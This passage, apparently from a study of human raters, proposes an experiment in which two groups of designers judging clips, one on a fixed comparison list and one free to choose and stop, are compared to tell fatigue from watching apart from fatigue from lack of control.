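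An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two groups of designers the same clips. One group would have to answer a fixed list of comparisons, while the other could choose what to watch and stop when satisfied. Both would rate their workload every ten minutes and judge a few early pairs again at the end. If the first group reported more strain and changed more answers even after the same amount of watching, lack of control would be a likely cause. If strain and changed answers increased equally in both groups, the watching itself would be the more likely cause, and letting people stop early would help mainly by shortening the session.
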